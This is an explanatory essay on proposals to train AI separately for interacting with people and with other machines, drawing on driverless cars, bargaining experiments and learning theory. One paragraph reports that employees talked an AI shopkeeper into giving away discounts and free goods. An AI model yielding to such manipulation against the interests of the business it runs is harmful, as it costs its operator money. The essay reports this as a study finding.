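# Training AI separately for interaction with people and with other machines

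## Three kinds of interaction and the proposal to train for each separately

When AI systems drive, bargain, set prices or converse, the result depends partly on how others behave. Many of these systems learn from human-human data, which are records of people interacting with each other, such as driving logs, bargaining rounds or conversations. In use, they interact with people who may know they are dealing with a machine, and with other machines. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) proposed that engineers train machines separately for each kind of interaction.

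The driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, are an example of the mismatch. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company relied heavily on manual driving data for years. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* reported on a video by Riley Rojas, a driver in Austin, Texas. When she meets a Waymo at a stop sign, she goes first even if it is not her turn, because she knows the car will stop. She could not be sure that a human driver would stop, so logs of human driving will contain few drivers who reason as she does.

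The habit she exploits was real, though one video is weak evidence about drivers in general. In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), an NPR interview, the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley said that the early cars always let the other driver go first when both reached a four-way stop at the same time. Waymo has since made its cars what it calls "confidently assertive", arguing that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. It has also changed the data the cars learn from. It now has far more driverless mileage than manual data, and it argues that no amount of manual driving can reproduce the "situations and reactions" a car meets when nobody is at the wheel.

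Human-human interaction is between people only. Human-machine interaction is between a person and an autonomous system, whether or not the person knows it is a machine. Machine-machine interaction is between autonomous systems, which may be copies of one system or come from different makers. Tsvetkova and others had sorted their design advice in much the same way before this proposal, in *Understanding Human-Machine Networks* (2015).

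Machine-machine interaction can arise without anyone planning it. In LSE's *How can we understand AI?*, Tsvetkova recounts how volunteer Wikipedia editors wrote small programs, called bots, to make simple corrections, and some of these bots undid each other's edits for years. In light of later work, Tsvetkova and colleagues now say that most of this back-and-forth was routine maintenance or reflected disagreements between the bots' human owners.

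### The proposal and its three orders of difference

The proposal takes up two sentences in a long review of research on mixed groups of people and machines. Because the three kinds of interaction differ, Tsvetkova and colleagues write, "machines should be specifically designed for each scenario, with separate training for each interaction". They give two examples of problems this could prevent. Bargaining algorithms trained on human-only markets may adapt poorly to negotiations between people and machines, so that the market underperforms. For this they cite a 2022 laboratory experiment by Erlei and co-authors. Driverless cars trained on human driving may fail to interact properly with each other and cause traffic jams. Here they cite a newspaper report of gridlock in Austin. Both examples come up again below, under laboratory bargaining and driverless cars in service.

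The journal version, *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), recommends more loosely in its abstract that engineers "explicitly design" AI for human-machine and machine-machine interactions. Design covers more than training, since it also includes rules that need no new data, such as requiring a car to signal its intentions.

Behind the recommendation is an account of why groups that include machines behave differently from groups of people. Tsvetkova and colleagues distinguish three orders of difference:

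- First-order differences arise because machines act differently from people. Hidden bots in a discussion forum change the outcome even if nobody suspects them and everyone goes on behaving as before.
- Second-order differences arise because people act differently towards machines than towards other people, and because machines also interact with each other.
- Third-order differences arise because all these parties influence one another. The mere suspicion that machines are present can change how people behave, and people who deal with machines or watch them may come to treat each other differently.

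Financial markets provide an example of the third order. The review cites experiments in which human traders acted more rationally when algorithms were trading in the same market, which reduced price bubbles. On the road, the third-order question would be whether drivers who learn to cut in front of driverless cars start cutting in front of each other.

Separate training addresses the second-order difference most directly, since it would replace records of how people treat people with records of how they treat machines. It helps less with the third-order difference. If the spread of machines changes how people behave in general, every set of records will become outdated, including the human-human one, and engineers will have to keep collecting new data.

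A machine takes part in only two of the three kinds of interaction, so in practice training for "each" means training with people who are dealing with a machine and training with other machines. Tsvetkova and colleagues do not say whether they want two policies (a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it has observed) or one policy trained with both. With two policies, the agent would have to recognise whether it is facing a person or a machine. It would also have to use both policies at once in some situations, because a driverless car at a junction may have a human driver on its left and another driverless car on its right.

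Human-machine interaction is also a broad category. In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The customers were employees who knew they were dealing with an AI, and they talked it into giving them many discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. Anthropic speculated that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. That training was also for dealing with people, but in a different role, and it seems to have made the model worse at running the shop.

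### Do people treat machines as they treat people?

The need for separate human-machine training depends on how far people's behaviour changes when the partner is a machine. Psychology has offered two answers.

In the 1990s Clifford Nass of Stanford University and his co-workers argued that "computers are social actors", meaning that the social rules people follow with each other also apply between people and computers. Their best-known experiment, from 1994, concerned politeness. People tend to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them about it than when a third party does. In the experiment, a computer taught participants some facts, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Some participants rated the computer on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, so participants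 seemed to be polite to the computer they were rating.

The theory behind this was evolutionary. For nearly all of human history, only living creatures, mostly people, showed rich social behaviour, and the brain evolved fast, automatic responses to it. A computer that gives similar cues triggers the same responses. Under this theory, experience with computers should make no difference, because the brain has had no time to evolve a separate reaction.

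That prediction failed in the one direct replication of the politeness study. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original script with 132 participants, compared with ten per condition in the original. The average was 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. Other studies fit this explanation only loosely. They found the social response with a voice navigation system in 2005 but not with a text chatbot in 2003, when few people can have been familiar with chatbots. Heyselaar also concedes that participants used to networked computers may have assumed that the first machine could see what they typed on the second, and so been polite on both. The result is strong evidence against the claim that social responses to computers are automatic and permanent, but it doesn't show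 how people treat a talking assistant or a car.

The second answer comes from later studies in which people play games for money with machines instead of other people, or judge machines' conduct. Tsvetkova and colleagues summarize this work and report that people feel less gratitude, anger and pride towards machines than towards other people, cooperate and share less with them, and demand more from them. People also judge machines more harshly for mistakes that cause harm. But people often trust advice from an algorithm more than advice from another person, they conform to robots' opinions, and they behave more generously towards a machine if it looks human or if its earnings go to a person.

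If the first view were entirely right, human-human data would be a sound basis for training machines to deal with people, and only machine-machine interaction would need separate training. If people do change their behaviour around machines, a system trained on human-human data faces a distribution shift, a difference between the situations it trained on and those it meets in use. The size and direction of that shift then have to be measured for each task.

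### How agents learn to interact

Three common training methods in this field differ in where the agent's partner comes from. A partner here is anyone or anything, including an opponent, whose actions affect the agent's result.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy π to copy recorded actions. The data are pairs of an observation o and the action a that a person took. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by maximising the sum of log π(a | o) over all pairs. This sum does not include what happens after an action. The partner affects training only through the recorded situations, and in human-human data that partner was a person interacting with another person.

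In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, is rewarded for the results, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. That total also depends on what the partner does, so it is best written J(π, ρ), where π is the agent's policy and ρ is the partner's. The agent therefore learns to respond well to the particular ρ it practises with. A recording cannot serve as that partner because it doesn't respond to the agent. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replaying logged traffic to stepping into a video, where the other cars move but don't react to the agent. Waymo therefore trains in simulations where the other traffic reacts.

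Practising on real people is usually too slow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2023) describes an agent built to bargain as a seller on eBay. Training it on the site, by making offers and reinforcing the profitable ones, would have been ideal but would have needed far too many attempts. The usual substitute for a real person is a human proxy, a model fitted to human data. If the data come from interactions between people, the proxy will respond to the agent as people respond to each other.

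In self-play, the agent trains with a copy of itself, so training maximises J(π, π) and the partner improves along with the agent. Self-play needs no human data. It is a narrow form of machine-machine training because the agent may settle on habits that only its copies share. For example, two copies that learn to always pass on the left will do well together but collide with a machine that learned to pass on the right.

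Developers often combine these methods for reasons unrelated to how people treat machines. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, found plain behaviour cloning insufficient for complex driving even with 30 million examples. They added artificial disturbances to the recorded driving to produce situations such as collisions, and penalised the bad outcomes. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) reports that, for a policy trained on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving, adding reinforcement learning to imitation cut failures in the hardest test scenarios by over 38 per cent. Cloned policies thus have weaknesses of their own, so when one does badly among machines, or among people who know it is a machine, the kind of interaction may not be the cause.

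### Two games that experimenters use

Much of the evidence on how people treat machines comes from two simple games with real payments.

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) receives a sum of money, say 10 dollars, and offers a share x to the other player (the responder). If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 10 − x. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, yet many people turn down offers they consider unfair.

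In this game, a wrong assumption about the partner can cost both players money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people accept 4 dollars from a human proposer 95 per cent of the time. An offer of 4 then earns the proposer 6 × 0.95 = 5.70 dollars on average, while an offer of 5 can earn at most 5. An agent that learned from human-human data would therefore offer 4. But if people are more demanding with a machine, and accept 4 dollars only 60 per cent of the time and 5 dollars 95 per cent of the time, the agent's offer earns 3.60 on average, when an offer of 5 would have earned 4.75. The responders lose too, because they get nothing when they refuse.

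In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Typical payoffs, with player A's points first, are these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. But both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In a single round, a player who cooperates must have some motive besides their own points, such as fairness or concern for the other player. Over repeated rounds, cooperating can also earn a player more points, because a partner can retaliate against defection. An experimenter can keep the payoffs fixed and change only what players believe about their partner. If players cooperate less when they believe the partner is a machine, that belief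 caused the drop.

### The kinds of evidence

A direct test of the proposal would compare agents that differ only in their training partners, testing each with people who know they face a machine and with unfamiliar machines. Training experiments come closest, though mostly in simple games and with few human participants. Theoretical work can establish the conditions under which a policy learned from one set of partners must fail with another, but not how often those conditions hold. Laboratory bargaining and cooperation games isolate the effect of knowing that the partner is a machine, but that machine is often a fixed program that does not learn, so the games test the proposal's premise without testing separate training.

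Studies of pricing and trading cover markets where firms have real money at stake. But a firm that adopts an algorithm usually changes other things too, which makes it hard to attribute a rise in prices to how the algorithm learned. Driving simulations can vary the share of automated cars, but their results depend on how realistically the simulated drivers react. Driverless cars in service meet real drivers and, increasingly, each other. The companies that run them continually revise their software and operating rules and publish only part of their data, so there is seldom enough detail to trace an incident back to training.

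## Theory: when a policy learned from human interaction fails with other partners

For any fixed partner policy ρ, at least one agent policy π is a best response, meaning that it maximizes the expected return J(π, ρ). Training on one kind of interaction fails when a best response to the training partner is a poor response to the partner the agent meets in use.

If the partner's policy does not change, the partner works like part of the environment. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, treat it this way. The chance that action a in situation s leads to situation s′ is then

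P_ρ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ρ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

The sum runs over the partner's possible actions b and weights each by how often the partner takes it. A new partner changes the weights, so the same action has different consequences. For example, pulling out at a junction is safe if the other driver nearly always waits, and dangerous otherwise.

Suppose an agent trains with partner ρ but meets partner ρ′ in use. Writing BR(ρ) for the best response to ρ, the cost of the mismatch is

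J(BR(ρ′), ρ′) − J(BR(ρ), ρ′).

The loss from reusing a policy with a new partner is the reward an agent trained for that partner would get, minus the reward the old agent gets with it. The loss is never negative, and it is zero whenever the old policy is still a best response. A new partner can therefore behave quite differently from the original one without making separate training worthwhile.

### A bargaining example in both directions

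In the earlier ultimatum example, an agent offered too little to people who are more demanding with a machine. A second example, also with invented numbers, shows how large that change in behaviour must be before it matters. Suppose a proposer divides 100 points, and in human-human data 90 per cent of responders accept an offer of 40 and all accept 50. Offering 40 then earns the proposer 60 × 0.9 = 54 points on average and offering 50 earns 50, so an agent that learns from these data will offer 40.

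If only half of responders accept 40 from a machine, the agent earns an average of 30 from that offer, while an offer of 50 still earns 50, so it loses 20 points a round by offering 40. The two offers earn the same when 60q = 50, at an acceptance rate q of about 83 per cent. If acceptance fell only from 90 to 85 per cent, the agent's earnings would drop from 54 to 51, but 40 would remain the best offer and retraining on human-machine data would not increase them.

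People might instead accept less from a machine than from a person. Suppose that half of responders accept 30 from a person, but 90 per cent accept it from a machine, and everyone accepts 40 from a machine. An offer of 30 from a person earns an average of only 70 × 0.5 = 35, so the agent still learns to offer 40. When responders know it is a machine, offering 40 earns it 60, while offering 30 would earn an average of 70 × 0.9 = 63. The agent offers too much but loses only 3 points, and responders average 40 points instead of 27.

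Engineers will notice an agent that offers too little more easily than one that offers too much, because people refuse half of the low offers but accept all of the high ones. The agent that offers too much has no offers of 30 in its records, so to find out that 30 would do better, it has to try offers that look worse on the evidence it has. Laboratory experiments, covered in the next section, have measured which way people's demands move.

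### People who respond to the policy itself

In the bargaining example, people react to the proposer being a machine. Drivers who learn that a particular car always gives way react instead to its policy. The partner's behaviour then depends on π, so the quantity to maximise becomes J(π, ρ(π)).

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this dependence for predictive models. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. The model's average error in use, which they call its performative risk, is

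PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss on a data point Z. Human-human data come from a world without the model, so a low error on those data does not guarantee a low performative risk.

Developers usually respond to a shift in the data by retraining on fresh records. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. The result is a performatively stable model, one that best fits the data it produces. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that any algorithm that learns continuously also converges to stability if, in the long run, it does as well on average as the best single model chosen in hindsight.

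A stable model is not necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a biased coin's chance of landing heads as ½ + θX, where X is a feature equal to +1 or −1. The actual chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the feature's effect on the coin and ε is how strongly the prediction itself affects that chance.

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, data collected before any model is in use give θ = 0.2. Once that model is in use, the best fit to the new data is θ = 0.24. The next round gives 0.248, and retraining settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The model with the lowest error in use has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33, because a bolder prediction makes the coin itself more predictable. Retraining never reaches this value because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how the new model will change them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in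 which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

A cautious car could get stuck in a similar way. Suppose drivers cut in front of it because it waits. The next version, trained on records of those encounters, learns that drivers cut in, so it also waits and drivers keep cutting in. Drivers might have learned to take turns with a more assertive car, but records collected with the cautious car cannot show this. Training on human-machine data therefore corrects for how people treat the current machine, which may differ from how they would treat a better one.

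Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Economists were then using statistical models to compare government policies, for instance to estimate how much output a country could gain by accepting higher inflation. Lucas pointed out that such models consist of people's decision rules, which depend on the conditions people expect. A change of policy changes those conditions, so it also changes the model.

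In one of his examples, output rises above its trend only when prices are higher than people expected. As long as average inflation stays the same, the records show a stable link between inflation and output. But a government that tries to exploit the link by permanently raising inflation gets no extra output, because people come to expect the higher rate.

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but he denied that this made them suitable for comparing policies. A human proxy has the same limitation. It may predict very accurately how people treat each other and still be a poor model for training an agent that people will treat as a machine. Engineers need to know how people's behaviour changes with the agent's policy. Lucas thought it possible to estimate such changes when policy follows announced rules that people understand. This is a reason to make a machine's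 behaviour simple and publicise it well.

### Mistakes that lead outside the data

Behaviour cloning can fail even when partners behave exactly as they do in the records. A policy's actions affect which situations it meets next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this breaks the usual assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution. For example, a cloned driving policy might drift towards the kerb, where careful human drivers rarely go. It has few examples to copy there, so it is likely to make another mistake.

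Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, the task lasts T steps, and each mistake adds a loss of 1. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected loss would be εT. In the worst case, the first mistake leads to situations in which every later action is also wrong, so a first mistake at step t adds a loss of T − t + 1. Summed over all steps, the expected loss is then roughly εT²/2. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, it rises from 0.1 to about 5. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives T²ε as the general upper limit on the extra loss, and in some problems the loss does grow with the square of T.

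Later work has narrowed this result. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed the common form of cloning that maximises the sum of log π(a | o). They proved that the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to T if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the policy applies one rule at every step. Continuous actions such as steering are harder. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task even when the physical system is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats this as definitive evidence that changing the learning procedure cannot solve the problem. It instead proposes changing how developers collect the data and using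 policies that commit to several actions at a time.

An unfamiliar partner can also lead the agent into situations missing from the data. Freihaut and colleagues proved that even unlimited records of two expert players may not be enough if the records omit situations that arise when one player departs from expert play.

A later paper, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025), gives an example with three situations. Play starts in the first, where player B chooses between the other two. In one, neither player scores, and in the other, they play a guessing game that favours player A. A skilled B never chooses the guessing game, so records of skilled players contain no example of how A should play it. A clone of A trained on those records has no data on how to play there, and a B that does choose the game can exploit it. No learning method restricted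 to those records can avoid this.

Logs of human driving have a similar gap, even though driving is not a contest of this kind. They contain few examples of how to respond to someone who cuts in as the Austin driver does.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The current policy acts, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the policy retrains on both the old and new examples. Freihaut and colleagues found that if an expert can be asked during training, the result no longer depends on what the original records cover. For driverless cars that will meet each other, this means putting them among other driverless cars, at least in simulation, to find which situations need labels.

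### Two cars that both wait

Clones can also get stuck with each other. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained clones to imitate people playing a cooperative cooking game. The clones sometimes repeated one action indefinitely, for example by walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone take a random action.

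The same thing can happen at a junction. Suppose two vehicles arrive together, and each either goes or waits at every step. A human driver goes with probability 0.9. A car that always waits does well with this driver, because the junction clears after 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 steps on average. But two cars that both follow this policy wait forever. The section on driverless cars in service covers standoffs between real driverless cars.

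The cars can break the deadlock by moving at random. If each car independently goes with probability p at each step, exactly one goes with probability 2p(1 − p), and both go with probability p². For p = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.18 and 0.01. If cars that both start can stop safely and try again, it takes an average of 1/0.18 = 5.6 steps until one goes alone. The first time either car moves, both move in about one case in 19. Raising p to 0.5 shortens the average wait to 2 steps but raises the chance of this conflict to one in three.

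A fixed priority rule does better. If both cars follow the rule that the one on the right goes first, the junction clears in a single step without conflict. The cars do not need to learn this rule from data, but their makers have to agree on it.

The random policy also makes the car perform worse with people. If the car goes with probability 0.1 and the human driver with probability 0.9, both go with probability 0.09. Exactly one goes with probability 0.82, down from 0.9 when the car always waits. The best value of p with this driver is therefore zero, which is the worst possible value with a copy of the car, so a car that cannot tell which it is facing has to compromise.

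### What self-play guarantees

Self-play would have exposed the deadlock in training, because two copies that never move earn no reward. Whether it also prepares an agent for unfamiliar partners depends on the game.

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Let π* be the agent's policy and v its return at that equilibrium. Then J(π*, ρ) ≥ v for every opponent ρ, including people and machines the agent has never played against. An opponent who pushed the agent's return below v would gain by changing policy alone, which the equilibrium rules out.

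The guarantee sets a minimum, not the best possible result. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy picks each option a third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, it breaks even on average, although always playing paper would win every round. The guarantee also applies only if self-play reaches the equilibrium. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play provably can do so in zero-sum games where players see everything, but may cycle in games that have hidden information, such as poker, or are not zero-sum.

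Bargaining and driving are not zero-sum, because a refused offer costs both bargainers and a collision harms both drivers. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show why this matters for an agent that expects perfect play. In the zero-sum game, the agent chooses a move that would earn 3 points against a perfect human opponent, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the game with shared payoffs, it chooses a move that would earn 8 with a perfect human partner, and gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

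Two machines can fail together without either making a mistake if their conventions clash, as when one passes on the left and the other on the right. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) defines an agent's vulnerability as its return with its training partner minus its return with the worst new partner. In a game where two players score 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise, a self-play agent scores 1 with its training partner but can score 0 with a new one, so its vulnerability is 1.

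*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show that self-play can steer agents away from the choice that would work with strangers. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents in self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 with their copies, but two agents from separate runs match only about one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out, so strangers can agree on it. Hu and colleagues trained agents to choose it by randomly relabelling the partner's options during training, which made arbitrary habits useless. They mention cars from different makers as a case where such agreement matters.

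Human-human data can help a machine learn which convention its partners follow. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) had ten simulated agents cross a grid to reach their goals. Separate self-play runs produced two incompatible conventions about which side of the road to use. When the researchers added a small number of recorded moves from the group an agent was to join, training became much more likely to settle on that group's convention. Where machines have to fit in with human customs, discarding the human records would remove the information that identifies the right convention.

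With three or more players, the guarantee can fail even if each pair plays a zero-sum game. In an example from MacQueen and Wright, two players attack each other while a third relaxes without defending itself. None of them can gain by changing policy alone, but if both attackers turn on the third player, that player loses. Self-play agents have nevertheless beaten professionals at multiplayer poker. In MacQueen and Wright's experiments with a small version of poker, self-play seemed to reach strategies that behave much like those of separate two-player games, where the guarantee holds.

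### Separate policies or one policy that knows its partner

Even if the best response differs between people and machines, a single policy can be enough if it takes the partner's type as an input. Let π(a | o, k) be a policy that chooses the action a from the observation o and the partner's type k. It can copy any policy for people when k is "person" and any policy for machines when k is "machine", so it can do whatever two separate policies can. It can also handle a junction with both kinds of partner at once, if k lists the type of each vehicle.

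The choice between separate policies and one conditional policy therefore matters less than which partners the training covers and whether the agent can recognise them. In the bargaining example, suppose half of responders know that the proposer is a machine and accept an offer of 40 only half the time, while the rest believe it is a person and accept 90 per cent of the time. An agent that can tell them apart offers 50 to those who know and 40 to those who don't, and earns an average of (50 + 54)/2 = 52 points a round. An agent that cannot tell them apart does best by offering everyone 50, which earns 50, so recognition adds just 2 points a round.

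Recognition also has to be reliable. If the agent misjudges a responder with probability e and acts on its judgement, its average earnings fall to 52 − 12e. Most of that loss comes from offering 40 to people who know it is a machine. Once e exceeds one in six, the agent would earn more by offering everyone 50.

A single policy can do the work of two, but training may not find it easily. It can learn skills such as braking from all the records, while separate policies each learn from only part of them. However, if human-human data far outnumber the rest, it may learn to ignore the partner's type. Only experiments can show which effect is larger for a given task.

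The types may also need to be finer than "person" and "machine". Machines from different makers can follow different conventions, and so can different people. Tsvetkova and colleagues recommend that developers take local driving culture into account when training driverless cars.

### Testing every training partner against every test partner

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presents a machines-only version of the direct test outlined earlier. The researchers trained pairs of agents in several separate runs and then paired agents from different runs, a test now known as cross-play. If D is the average return of agents that trained together and O is the average return of agents from different runs, the proportional loss is (D − O)/D, so agents that average 20 with their training partners and 15 with agents from other runs lose 25 per cent.

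In a game of laser tag, agents that had learned independently scored much lower when paired with agents they had not trained with. Training agents against a mix of policies cut the loss to 5.5 per cent. In two other games there was no such loss, presumably because the agents did not need to coordinate. So separate training is likely to matter only where the result depends strongly on what the partner does.

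A full test would include people. The table shows what the theory leads one to expect from each combination.

| Trained with | Tested with people who know it is a machine | Tested with copies of itself | Tested with unfamiliar machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-human data | Worse if people treat machines differently enough to change the best response | Risk of deadlock | Risk of deadlock or clashing habits |
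| People who know it is a machine | Good, until people adapt to it | Risk of deadlock | Risk of deadlock or clashing habits |
| Copies of itself | Poor where people follow other conventions | Good | Poor where several conventions work |
| A variety of machines | Uncertain | Good if the variety includes similar agents | Good if the variety is wide enough |
| People and machines, with the type given | Good | Good | Good if training covered similar machines |

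Results can be compared within a column but not along a row, because some partners are easier to work with. If the proposal is right, then in each column, agents trained with that kind of partner will clearly beat agents trained on human-human data. All agents need the same amount of data and computing time. Otherwise, a difference in results may come from the amount of training instead of the partner. Each row also needs several training runs, because agents trained by self-play can settle on a different convention each time.

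Two further comparisons help to explain a poor score. Carroll and colleagues trained an agent directly with the simulated person used in their test, to estimate how well any agent could do with that partner. Without that estimate, a low score might only mean that people play less well than machines. Researchers can also test agents with people who believe they are dealing with a person. If an agent trained on human-human data does badly even then, people's attitude to machines cannot be the reason, and compounding errors are a more likely explanation.

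Researchers would also have to repeat the tests with people after the agent has been in use for some time. Drivers who have learned that a car always gives way behave differently around it than drivers meeting it for the first time.

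## Laboratory bargaining between people and machines

The ultimatum examples use invented acceptance rates, whereas bargaining experiments measure them. Most record only how people react to a machine. One from 2020 also shows what happens when a machine learns from people bargaining with each other and its new partners find out about it.

### A decision aid trained on human-human bargaining

Erlei, Awounang Nekdem and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Algorithmic Decision Making on Human Behavior*, had 1,178 crowd workers in the United States play an ultimatum game over one dollar. Without seeing the offer, responders stated the smallest amount they would accept, and the deal went through if the offer was at least that much.

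The researchers first ran the game without a machine and used 100 of these rounds to build a decision aid for proposers. The aid had no information about the individual responder. It tried every possible offer on the 100 recorded rounds and picked the one that would have earned proposers the most, which was an even split. Proposers could enter an offer and see how likely responders were to accept it.

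About 90 per cent of proposers consulted the aid. In the basic version they then raised their offers from 41.5 to 45.7 cents on average, and the share of failed deals fell from 31 to 23 per cent. Responders gained 5.8 cents each and proposers 2.8. These responders did not know the aid existed, so they had no reason to behave differently from the people in the records.

Another 105 responders stated a minimum, were then told that the proposer could use a recommendation system, and could revise their answer. Their average minimum rose from 41.4 to 43.8 cents. Erlei and colleagues call this rise only "directional", because some responders raised their minimum and others lowered it, by 10 cents on average. The share of failed deals rose from 22.9 to 27.6 per cent, but a change at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. A further 105 responders also read an explanation of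 how the system had learned. Their average minimum rose from 38.9 to 41.1 cents, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.022).

Resentment seems to explain part of the change. In the group without an explanation, 34 per cent agreed that it was unfair for the proposer to have the aid, and these people raised their minimum by 7.8 cents. The reported p-value of 0.049 fits a one-sided test, but a two-sided test, which the other comparisons use, would give about 0.10. In the group with the explanation, 25 per cent called the aid unfair, and their increase of 3.3 cents could easily be due to chance. The explanation therefore made people less resentful, but they still asked for more than before.

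The aid became less accurate. Of the 105 responders who did not know about it, 6 would have refused an even split. Of the 105 who knew but had no explanation, 19 would have refused. A proposer who followed the aid would have earned an average of about 47 cents from the first group and 41 from the second. Some of this gap may be due to chance differences between the groups, but the 2024 proposal predicts this kind of loss for a system trained on human-human data.

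Retraining would help only if some other offer earned more with people who know about the aid. To earn more than the even split, an offer of 55 cents would have to be accepted by more than 91 per cent of them, and an offer of 40 cents by more than 68 per cent. If the 19 who refused half wanted much more than half, the aid's advice was still right but worth less.

A person still made every offer in this experiment, so the responders may have objected to an opponent having a tool they lacked rather than to machines as such. They might have reacted the same way to a proposer with a human adviser, but no treatment included one.

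### Choosing whom to bargain with

In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) let a machine make the offer. Their 480 participants played a version of the ultimatum game in which responders chose their opponent: a person, a person with an AI decision aid, or an autonomous AI system acting for a person who did nothing. Most responders chose a human opponent, and responders demanded more from the autonomous system before agreeing to a deal.

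The researchers also paid responders for accurate predictions of what each opponent would do, so they could compare each choice with the responder's own expectations. When responders expected to earn most from the human proposer, most chose the human, consistent with self-interest. But when they expected to earn most from the autonomous system, the great majority gave up the extra money they expected in order to avoid it.

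Tsvetkova and colleagues cite this experiment for their bargaining example, but it supports the example only indirectly. It tests how people react to different opponents. It does not test separate training, because it does not compare an algorithm that learned from human-human records with one that learned from human-machine records. An aversion this strong would also harm a system trained on human-machine bargaining, since a better offer cannot help once the responder has gone elsewhere.

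Letting people choose whether to deal with a machine can also skew the training data. If the people who most dislike machines avoid them, the records come from people who mind them less. An agent trained on those records may do badly where everyone has to deal with it.

### Refusing low offers from a machine

Experiments that assign people a human or computer opponent have produced mixed results. In a 2003 experiment, Sanfey and co-workers found that people refused unfair offers less often from a computer than from a person. The usual explanation is that a low offer from a computer is not an insult, because a computer has no intentions. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* adds that the participants still refused many unequal offers from the computer, although no human partner would have received the larger share.

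Most of the older studies agree with Sanfey's, according to the review in Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, but one from 2013 found the opposite. Treiman and colleagues ran two experiments, with 213 and 335 people, and found no difference between offers from an AI and offers from a person. They suggest that their design may have dulled people's emotions, because participants played online and saw only an anonymous outline of their partner. In some earlier studies, a human proposer had sat across the table.

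In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025) had people play a 21-round ultimatum game. People refused offers that put them at a disadvantage more often when these came from an AI, and reported more negative feelings about them. But they refused offers that favoured them more often when these came from a person. A bargaining machine would thus have its low offers refused more often than a person would, while people would accept its generous ones with fewer scruples.

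In contrast, *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) reports that people generally did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents. It also made little difference whether the algorithm imitated human behaviour, maximised its own gains or was left unexplained to participants. People who dislike bargaining with a machine may therefore not be reassured to hear that it has learned from human behaviour.

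The largest experiment found that people demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a person. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied 2,905 people in five games, including the ultimatum game. ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the two players, who kept the proceeds. The smallest offer that responders would accept was 4.12 from a person and 4.17 from ChatGPT. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.027) but is only about 1 per cent.

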